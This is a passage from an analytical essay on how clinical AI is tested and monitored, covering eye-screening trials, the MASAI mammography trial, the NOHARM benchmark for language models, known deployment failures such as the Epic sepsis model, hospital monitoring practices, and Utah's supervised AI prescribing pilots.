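The estimated sensitivity was above the 85% goal, but its confidence interval extended below 85%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity was at least 85%. The formal test only required the trial to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which it did comfortably. At the same estimated sensitivity, showing that the true sensitivity was above 85% would have taken about 1,000 ill patients, five times as many as the trial had.

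The researchers designed the trial with advice from the FDA, and they write that the goals reflected regulatory requirements and expected enrolment. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) add that the thresholds came from an FDA-led consultation with clinical experts from around the world, but they give the thresholds as 80% for both measures. Neither paper derives the numbers from the relative harm of a missed case and a false alarm. The 2018 paper treats sensitivity as the safety measure because an eye specialist will examine everyone the software flags before any treatment.

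The table shows how many errors each standard would allow among 1,000 people, 200 of whom had the disease.

| | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At the measured rates | 26 | 74 |
| At the goals (85% and 82.5%) | 30 | 140 |
| At the limits used in the formal test (75% and 77.5%) | 50 | 180 |

Most of the missed cases were less urgent. Of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, the software detected 37, including all 16 with the most advanced form. A missed milder case might be caught at the next yearly test, but fewer than half of people with diabetes in the US follow the recommended schedule.

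Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same grading standard. This is a good reason to think the software could improve on existing care, but it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, because those doctors examined different patients and the trial did not test doctors alongside the software.

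IDx-DR is less opaque than many image readers. Separate components look for signs that ophthalmologists use, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their results. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this design lowers the risk of ethnic bias, because these signs are the same in every group. But clinic staff received a result without an explanation. The FDA's order authorising the system listed clinical performance testing and software checks among the safeguards against false positives. Measured performance therefore provided much of the assurance that, on the explanation view, should come from an explanation, and knowledge of the design provided some.

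### Later eye disease systems

The 2024 paper tests a version of the software for a cheaper, handheld camera that takes one lower-contrast picture of each eye and covers less of the retina. Among the 567 people with usable results at eight US primary care sites, per-person sensitivity was 81.5% and specificity was 82.2%. The new version passed the formal test, which again used thresholds of 75% and 77.5%, but both results were below the goals of the 2018 trial.

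The handheld version missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, or 23%. Twelve of the 14 had swelling at the centre of the retina, and none had symptoms of vision loss. Expert readers who looked at the same pictures missed all 14 and nine more, mainly because the damage lay outside the photographed area. Explaining the software's reasoning could not have revealed damage that was not in the picture.

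The software's measured sensitivity depended heavily on the reference standard. For individual eyes, it was 97.3% against experts who graded the same handheld pictures but 79.6% against experts who had the wider images and scans. A company that published only the first figure would make its product look far safer.

Abràmoff and colleagues defend the less sensitive handheld version because more clinics can afford it. They calculate that it will find more disease overall than the desktop version if it reaches at least 1.07 times as many people. They cite insurance data showing that only 15.3% of people with diabetes have regular eye examinations, so wider access could easily outweigh the lost sensitivity. This is a good argument for putting the handheld camera in clinics that have no camera, but not for replacing a desktop camera that a clinic already uses.

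A rival system, AEYE-DS, also needs only one picture per eye. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of it. Several of the paper's authors work for the system's maker. The table compares the per-person results from these trials with those of the earlier systems.

| Trial | Sensitivity goal | Measured sensitivity | Specificity goal | Measured specificity |
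|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, desktop camera | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) |
| Later version, handheld camera | 80% | 81.5% (at least 76.9) | 80% | 82.2% (at least 78.4) |
| AEYE-1, desktop camera | 82% | 93% (83–97) | 87% | 91% (88–94) |
| AEYE-2, handheld camera | 82% | 92% (79–97) | 87% | 94% (90–96) |
| AEYE-3, handheld camera | 82% | 93% (80–97) | 87% | 89% (85–92) |

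AEYE-1 is the only trial in which the whole interval for sensitivity lies above the goal. It had only 57 ill patients, and the software missed four of them. AEYE-2 used a handheld camera to photograph 317 of the same people again, so it tests the camera but adds no new patients.

Dvey-Aharon and colleagues present the 93% in AEYE-1 as an improvement on the 87% for IDx-DR, which used the same model of camera. But the confidence intervals overlap widely, and about 12% of people in AEYE-1 had the disease, compared with about 24% in the 2018 IDx-DR trial. Testing both systems on the same people would show whether one performs better.

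These goals allow 15 to 20 missed cases per 100, far more than the five missed emergencies per 100 that Swedish physicians would accept from an AI assessing chest pain. The lower standard is partly reasonable because retinopathy is less urgent. According to the 2024 paper, about 18.5% of people with disease at or above the level these systems are meant to detect would develop the most advanced form within three years without treatment. A missed case is still serious for someone who does not return for another test.

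### Breast screening with and without AI

None of these eye trials followed patients to see whether testing protected their sight. MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, came closer to measuring the effect on patients. From April 2021 to December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues compared two ways of reading mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or higher, they could also see marks on suspicious areas after first reading the images without the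 marks.

A radiologist read every examination and decided whether to clear the woman or call her back. The trial therefore tested a way of sharing work between radiologists and software, and its results cannot show that the software would be safe alone.

The researchers set a safety limit for an interim analysis of 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to three cancers per 1,000 women. They expected about five per 1,000 in the standard group, so the limit was very loose, allowing a drop of up to 40%. The interim analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the standard group. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm, and the AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, gives detection rates for the whole trial of 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group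 and 5.0 in the standard group.

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers at screening does not prove that women benefit. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. These cancers tend to have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

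The researchers decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. Lång and colleagues explain this margin only by saying that they considered both the number of interval cancers and the reading workload. The margin allows about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. Setting it meant judging how much risk women should bear to save radiologists' time, and the women themselves might have chosen a different margin.

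In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the results.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (larger tumours) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
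| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial met its goal. The result is compatible with 35% fewer interval cancers, 18% more, or anything in between. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, which treats the trial's estimate as an established effect.

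Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, those found at screening plus interval cancers, that screening caught, so it can rise even if interval cancers barely fall. With AI, screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. It therefore seems that most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have come to light within two years. Finding them early may still help if they would have become dangerous later, but some may never have needed treatment. In the interim analysis, AI screening found 60 cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the standard group, and Lång and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean some overtreatment. However, Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers, which are more likely to be dangerous.

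All the readings took place at one centre, with one brand of mammography machine and one version of the software. Most of the 16 radiologists were experienced, and they knew which group each examination belonged to. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read. Lång and colleagues kept the images so they could test later versions of the software against the same outcomes. Such tests would quickly show whether an update had changed the scores, but not how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

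Even with these limits, MASAI is among the best evidence for the validation view. Radiologists received the software's scores and marks without an explanation for them, and the trial compared outcomes for women with and without that help. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that tested greater reliance on software. Replacing one of two radiologists with AI led to 4% more detected cancers, and using AI alone led to 2% fewer (interval from 7% fewer to 4% more). That study compared methods of reading the same women's images, so it could not compare later outcomes between groups as MASAI did.

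### Language models on consultation cases

A request for medical advice can have many acceptable answers, and an answer can cause harm by leaving something out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) created a benchmark, or standard set of test cases, to measure this, and they released a full revision in 2026.

They began with questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and they altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. The final 100 cases covered ten specialties. The grading worked as follows:

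1. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Physicians merged duplicates and checked the list, leaving 4,249 actions.
2. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 meant that taking it could.
3. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so.
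4. A language model compared each answer with the list. It agreed with physicians' own comparisons about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. Its answer included medical reasons for taking the risk that a doctor in a hurry might have found persuasive.

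The main comparison covered 20 general language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing would have been severely harmful in 37% of cases, so even the worst model did better than inaction.

The clinical tools had the lowest severe error rates, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) identifies the system with the 2.9% rate as AMBOSS's own product, LiSA. The benchmark includes ten variations of each case, which are too similar to count as 1,000 separate patients. Three severe errors in 100 independent cases would give a confidence interval from about 1% to 8.5%, so a lead of one or two percentage points gives a hospital little evidence that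 one tool is safer than another.

These figures measure the potential for harm if a clinician treats the answer as complete and follows it exactly. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The grading model also often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. The rate of harm in practice could therefore be much lower.

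Omissions are still hard for clinicians to catch because nothing in the answer shows that something is missing, as with fractures that BoneView leaves unmarked. Explaining the recommendations that are present would not help much.

Performance also fell for every system when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice. The clinical tools were less sensitive to these changes than the general models. Doctors describe the same problem in different ways, so a model that passes on one wording may fail on another.

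### Physicians with and without a language model

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the plans against the same list of actions and gave more weight to more serious errors.

Physicians scored higher when they could use AI, but they still scored below leading models working alone. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out good recommendations it had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and the model's answers in those conversations, so the physicians had knowledge that those answers lacked.

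The physicians used too little of the advice, which seems to be the opposite of the usual worry about automation bias. But the study did not deliberately include wrong advice, so it cannot show how well they would have caught the model's mistakes. The scoring also favours long, complete plans, even though a physician may arrange a routine follow-up visit without writing it down. The result is good evidence that AI can improve written plans, but not that patients would do better.

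Having one model review another's answer also sometimes reduced errors. It worked best when a strong model did the final review and when the models came from different companies. That fits the earlier finding that models often share errors.

Scores for new models soon follow each release. Phull, Doximity's chief medical officer, says in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (2026) that the company's clinical tool did better on NOHARM than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but gives no figures. A different benchmark, Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, tested 20 models on 900 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 73.5, but its lead over the next four models was too small to show that it was better. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, scored −116.6, lower than the score for sending every patient for urgent attention.

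Cortico also had to replace its answer key, because the old labels differed from a reference on 37 of 142 cases. A hospital that buys a system because of its benchmark score should find out how the benchmark's makers checked the answer key.

### Language models in real clinics

Studies of language models in real care are rarer than tests on written cases. One of the largest, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the model. Patients' own reports of how they felt afterwards did not clearly differ between the two groups.

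The design avoids a weakness of NOHARM, because the clinicians were treating real patients and could question or examine them. The model also served as a second check, so clinicians had usually formed an opinion before seeing its advice. However, OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, helped run the study. Fewer errors in the records also do not necessarily mean better health. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so a study needs a great many visits to detect an effect on recovery. Wu and colleagues add that expert review of a sample of cases cannot reliably find the rare, severe failures that matter most for safety.

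### What each kind of test can support

A test can justify trust only in the claim that it actually examined.

| Kind of test | Example | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against a reference standard | IDx-DR | This version detects this disease at about this rate in patients like these |
| Benchmark of written cases | NOHARM | This system makes fewer serious errors than another on these cases |
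| Errors in real visits | The Nairobi study | Clinicians in these clinics make fewer errors with this system |
| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | MASAI | Patients do no worse, within a stated margin, when clinicians use this system in this way |

The last claim matters most to patients, but a randomised trial cannot replace the other tests. MASAI took years and enrolled about 106,000 women, and it does not show how often Transpara would be wrong without radiologists. A hospital can repeat an accuracy test on its own patients much faster. Accuracy tests are more informative for an autonomous system such as IDx-DR than for one that advises clinicians, because no clinician can improve or worsen the answer before it takes effect. The patient's health still depends on whether a positive result leads to an appointment and treatment.

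*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software looks for abnormalities in images. Such tasks are easier to certify partly because the software can give only a few answers. Experts can grade each patient once and reuse that grade to test any number of systems. For NOHARM, by contrast, physicians had to rate about 42 possible actions per case, three times each, and would have to rate a new list of actions for each new case.

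The population is also easier to define for IDx-DR than for a language model. IDx-DR is for adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy, so researchers could recruit a sample of them. Nobody can take a similar sample of all the questions a doctor might ask a language model. Good results on 100 outpatient consultations are little evidence of how a model would perform in an intensive care emergency, and Wu and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to hospital inpatients or simple primary care visits.

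Outcomes are also harder to choose for trials of tools that give general advice. Researchers could count interval cancers in the MASAI trial, but a tool that advises on rashes, seizures and kidney disease has no single outcome that would show whether it helps. Its developer may also replace the model before a long trial ends. The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study used GPT-5.4 in April 2026, and by October Doximity was comparing its tool with GPT-5.6 Sol.

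A hospital could make a language model easier to certify by limiting what it does. For example, the hospital could use the model only to determine whether a patient's kidney function calls for a lower dose of a particular drug. Pharmacists could then write an answer key, test the model on several hundred past patients, and set separate limits on how often its errors would lead to doses that are too high or too low. The hospital would lose the range of uses that makes these tools popular, but it would know much more about the model's remaining errors.

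A system tested and certified for only one disease may miss another that the patient has. In the 2018 eye trial, IDx-DR did not flag six people whose optic nerves had a feature that can be a sign of glaucoma. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had the disease. These cases do not count against IDx-DR's sensitivity because it was not designed to find glaucoma, but a patient who hears only that the eye test was clear may not know that it did not check for glaucoma.

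## What happened when systems were put into use

Developers' tests before release miss some faults. In the best-known cases, researchers found them by inspecting the model itself or by testing it at another hospital, sometimes partly by luck.

### Asthma as a sign of low risk

The model described earlier, which rated asthmatics with pneumonia as low risk, came from a large US project in the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains how the fault was discovered.

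The most accurate candidate was a neural network. On one set of records, it ranked a patient who died above one who survived 86% of the time (an AUC of 0.86), compared with 77% for logistic regression. Random guessing would give 50%.

Nobody could see how the network reached its predictions, but the project was also testing a method that learns readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real, but it reflected the intensive care these patients usually received.

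The researchers inferred that the network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, perhaps by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they could not know what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and therefore looked safe to send home. The researchers considered the network too risky even for a clinical trial and chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

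The researchers were lucky that a readable model had learned from the same kind of records. The network's accuracy figures did not reveal the problem, and tests at other hospitals would have produced similarly good results if those hospitals also treated asthmatics intensively.

Readable models have improved since then. Caruana and colleagues used one that fits a separate risk curve for each of 46 facts about a patient, adds terms for ten pairs of facts, and sums the results. Its AUC was 0.858 on 4,352 test patients, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which is much less readable, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The curves again showed asthma as protective. They also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the researchers suspected was again due to earlier or more aggressive treatment.

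The asthma pattern stood out because doctors know asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A misleading pattern that matched medical intuition would have been much harder to notice. Correcting the fault also involves guesswork, because nobody can tell from the records of asthmatics who received intensive care how many would have died at home. The corrected model might even look slightly less accurate than the dangerous one when tested on the old records.

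### X-rays that gave away the hospital

In 2018, John Zech and co-authors trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai in New York. A network trained on images from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions. On images from Indiana University's hospitals, which had supplied no training data, its AUC fell to 0.815.

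Pneumonia appeared in about 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of the NIH images, so an image's source was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Zech and co-authors showed that a network could identify the source almost perfectly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images. Heat maps suggested that the network was using the corners of the images, where radiographers place metal markers that differ between hospitals.

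Testing elsewhere exposed this fault, and the heat maps then helped explain it. The original test could not have exposed it because its images had the same hospital marks as the training images.

Developers now often train on images from many hospitals, which makes any one hospital's marks less useful for prediction. But the network in this study also learned from more than one source, and the mixture created the shortcut. A hospital considering an image reader should therefore ask for results from sites that supplied no training images, then test the software on its own patients.

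### Sepsis alerts at Michigan

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model when Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and co-authors published an independent test of it in 2021. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

| Result at Michigan | Number of stays |
|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
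| Model gave an alert | 6,971 |
| Model gave an alert and patient developed sepsis | 843 |
| Patient developed sepsis without an alert | 1,709 |

The sepsis model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics. These patients, who had the most to gain from an alert, made up 7% of all sepsis cases.

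The researchers discovered all of this using patient records and a definition of sepsis, without needing explanations of individual scores. Any large hospital could have obtained the records and definition it needed for the same check before turning the alerts on.

Inspecting the model might still have given clinicians an earlier warning, but Epic kept the model secret. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A clinician who saw that on a list of inputs would have suspected that the model was partly repeating what doctors already believed. But the list could not have shown how many cases the model missed.

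The news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, adopted a more standard definition of sepsis and begun advising hospitals to train the model on their own data. In the 2026 tests of the second version, described earlier, most alerts were still false, though hospitals now have independent figures from several sites.

### What inspection and testing each found

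These cases give each side of the debate something to answer.

| Fault | How it came to light | Whether the other method would have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma rated as low risk | Reading a rule-based model | Testing elsewhere would probably have missed it |
| Hospital marks on X-rays | Testing at another hospital | Heat maps gave a clue to the cause |
| Weak sepsis alerts | Testing at another hospital | The list of inputs could have raised suspicion, but not measured the misses |

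A supporter of the validation view can fairly say that the X-ray and sepsis models had too little validation, but the asthma case is harder to dismiss. The records correctly showed who had died. More tests on similar records could not have shown who would die if sent home, which is what the hospital needed to know. Only a trial, or someone who understood how the model treated asthma, could have revealed the danger.

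The asthma case supports inspecting models before release more strongly than it supports explaining every output to clinicians. Researchers found the fault by studying a whole model before anyone used it, and they had time to ask why a rule looked wrong. A clinician who sees an explanation for one patient on a busy ward has a much harder task, as the experiments with heat maps showed.

Developers can partly check even an opaque model by training a readable model on the same records, as the pneumonia project happened to do, and asking clinicians to look for patterns that treatment might have caused. This would not reveal everything the opaque model had learned, but it would be inexpensive and might find faults that no accuracy test could.

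### How monitoring works

A model that was sound at release can get worse as patients, equipment or treatments change. To notice this, a hospital has to keep comparing outputs with outcomes:

1. Before release, choose the outcomes to record, the limits on performance and the person who will act if the model breaches them.
2. Save every output with its time, the software version and what the clinician did next.
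3. Establish the true condition of the patients the model flagged, and of at least a random sample of those it cleared.
4. Compare the error rates with those found in testing, both overall and for important groups of patients.
5. If a rate passes its limit, investigate, restrict the model's use or switch it off.

In the third step, hospitals can easily neglect patients the system cleared. Flagged patients get further tests that show whether the flag was right, while a patient whose condition was missed may go to another hospital or never receive the correct diagnosis. A hospital that follows up only flagged patients can measure positive predictive value but not sensitivity.

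Some outcomes also take years to appear, such as missed breast cancers and the events that five-year risk scores predict. By then, the developer may have replaced the software.

Treatment can also distort the results by making a correct warning look like a false alarm, as with the blood pressure forecasts described earlier, or by making a model look better than it is, when the score rises because doctors have started treatment. In a 2024 study of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan, Fahad Kamran and co-authors found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, so a monitoring system that ignored timing would have reported that the model was working well. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they used only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture.

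Because patient outcomes take time to learn, hospitals also watch for changes they can see immediately, such as missing data or a jump in the share of patients flagged. Samuel Finlayson and co-authors described an example in 2021. The University of Michigan had switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, after the pandemic changed the mix of patients and the model began producing spurious alerts.

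A gradual decline is harder to detect. Suppose a hospital has 50 sepsis cases a month and its model normally misses 10. The number of misses will vary by chance, so the hospital has to decide how many should trigger an investigation. The table shows what would happen if sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, or five more missed cases a month.

| Misses in a month that trigger an investigation | False alarms if nothing has changed | Average time to detect the fall | Extra missed cases by then |
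|---|---|---|---|
| 19 or more | About one in 33 years | 7 months | About 35 |
| 16 or more | About one in 32 months | Just over 2 months | About 12 |

The lower trigger seems clearly better here, since 23 fewer missed cases easily justify an unnecessary investigation every two or three years. A hospital with five sepsis cases a month would take far longer to detect the same decline, so small hospitals need to pool their results.

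Switching a model off can also cause harm if staff have come to depend on it. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), recommends planning before release how staff will work without the model, and naming who reviews the monitoring results and who makes the final decision on safety.

### How many hospitals monitor their models

Many US hospitals say they evaluate their models, but surveys show little about how well they do it. Paige Nong and co-authors reported in 2025 that, in a 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. In ASTP's figures for 2024, about four in five hospitals using predictive AI reported some evaluation or monitoring after release. A hospital that had checked one model once could truthfully report this, and the figure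 does not show whether anyone looked for missed cases.

Joyce and colleagues, who spoke to health systems, developers and regulators, found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI. Many health systems lacked the expertise to anticipate the risks. Bryan Health, one of their examples of good organisation, had five groups that assessed proposed tools, each with its own 12 questions, but was still working out how to monitor tools after release.

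Clinicians may assume that someone else is checking these systems. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Participants largely left trust and accountability to institutions, while the clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. The sample is small, but the findings point to a weakness in relying on institutional trust, which is justified only if the institution actually checks the systems.

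### Why incident reports miss AI errors

Hospitals have systems for reporting accidents and near misses, but they depend on someone noticing a problem and linking it to its cause. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients and families are often the first to detect harm, yet most AI used in hospitals is invisible to them. Staff may not know that a tool is part of their work either. If a sepsis alert fails to appear, a nurse may report late treatment and attribute it to a busy shift.

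Consistent errors are particularly easy to overlook. If a model underestimates risk in one group of patients, each case may look like ordinary bad luck, and only a comparison across many patients will reveal the pattern. Frequent software updates make errors harder to spot, because they can change a tool's risks without its users knowing.

Duke's hospitals have added an AI flag to their existing incident form. When someone uses it, a clinician with AI expertise and the people responsible for the model join the investigation. The hospitals also track how often AI-related problems occur and how serious they are. The flag should speed up investigations, but it works best when the person filling in the form suspects AI was involved. It can supplement, but not replace, systematic comparison of AI outputs with outcomes.

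### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has tried to build monitoring into how it introduces autonomous AI. The state can suspend some of its rules for a company that agrees to test a product under supervision. In January 2026, it began a pilot with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions. The software checks the patient's identity and medicines, asks about side effects and changes in health, then either approves a renewal for up to 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

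In October, Nolla Health began a pilot in which software issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the software can choose from only eight creams and gels. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the pilot excludes people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, and the company must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

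Supervision loosens in stages. A third company, Legion, has similar stages for its renewal software.

| Pilot | A doctor approves each case first | A doctor reviews each case afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% each month |
| Legion, renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | A random sample each month |
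| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | A regular sample |

For Nolla's last stage, KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample, while HealthDay reports a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions. Accounts of Doctronic's second stage differ more seriously. The table follows the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases at that stage. For 1,000 patients, Fierce Healthcare's figure would mean about 100 reviews, compared with 1,000 under the draft agreement.

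A system should not move to the next stage just because it has reached a certain number of patients. Doctronic's agreement lists measures, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass marks for them. Legion's terms do set pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*, doctors must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

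### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered this overcautious in 31% of them.

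For every 100 requests, the software approved 72 and referred 28. Doctors questioned six or seven of the approvals and found about nine of the referrals unnecessary. The questionable approvals matter more for safety, since unnecessary referrals mainly waste time.

Fierce Healthcare adds that a second doctor reviewed the approvals that the first had questioned. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This figure is inflated because the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A second doctor who checked the 91% that the first accepted might have questioned some of those too. The sample was small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic. They judged each renewal on the information that the software had gathered, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about an important symptom.

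Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's standard of more than 98%. But doctors also disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's software as often as they agreed among themselves. If that is right, even an excellent system might fail to reach 98%. A better standard would limit the number of seriously wrong approvals, as judged by independent doctors, and allow harmless differences of opinion.

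After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's analysis rated the disagreements a minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, and it has since begun an independent evaluation.

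In April, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, saying in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This was a reasonable defence of the first stage, but it did not answer the board's concern about renewals without a doctor's prior approval.

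The later pilots have stronger protections. Nolla met the board before its launch, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that another new renewal pilot, run by August AI, has clearer liability rules and a third-party evaluation. August AI also needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight.

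### What 100 or 500 clean cases can show

If Nolla's first 100 patients all do well, this would show only that the rate of serious harm is below about 3%, by the rule of three. If the first 500 all do well, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Nolla estimates that 100,000 people in Utah have active acne, so a rate of 0.6% could mean 600 serious harms if the software treated them all.

The next table shows how likely a clean record would be at different true rates of harm.

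| True rate of serious harm | Chance of no harm in 100 patients | Chance of no harm in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

The stages are therefore good at catching common faults but poor at catching rare ones. This may be acceptable for acne creams, because their usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and some are already sold without a prescription. Most of the evidence that they rarely cause serious harm comes from long experience with the drugs, and very little comes from the first 500 patients.

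The same reasoning is weaker for Doctronic, whose original list had 192 drugs, including the blood thinner apixaban and the heart rhythm drug flecainide. If each patient renewed one drug, 250 patients would provide an average of 1.3 cases per drug, and 1,250 would provide 6.5. Some drugs might have no cases. Good results with common blood pressure tablets would be little evidence that the software renews flecainide safely. August AI's plan to start with lower-risk drugs is more sensible, and the state could also require a minimum number of reviewed cases for each group of riskier drugs.

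A review that finds no errors is also weaker evidence than a patient who stayed well, because doctors can miss mistakes. If they miss half of the serious errors, 500 reviews that find none show only that the true rate is below about 1.2%. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people become less vigilant when an automated system rarely fails. A doctor who has approved 200 sound renewals in a row may read the next one less carefully. The state could measure this by planting errors, as suggested earlier for testing explanations.

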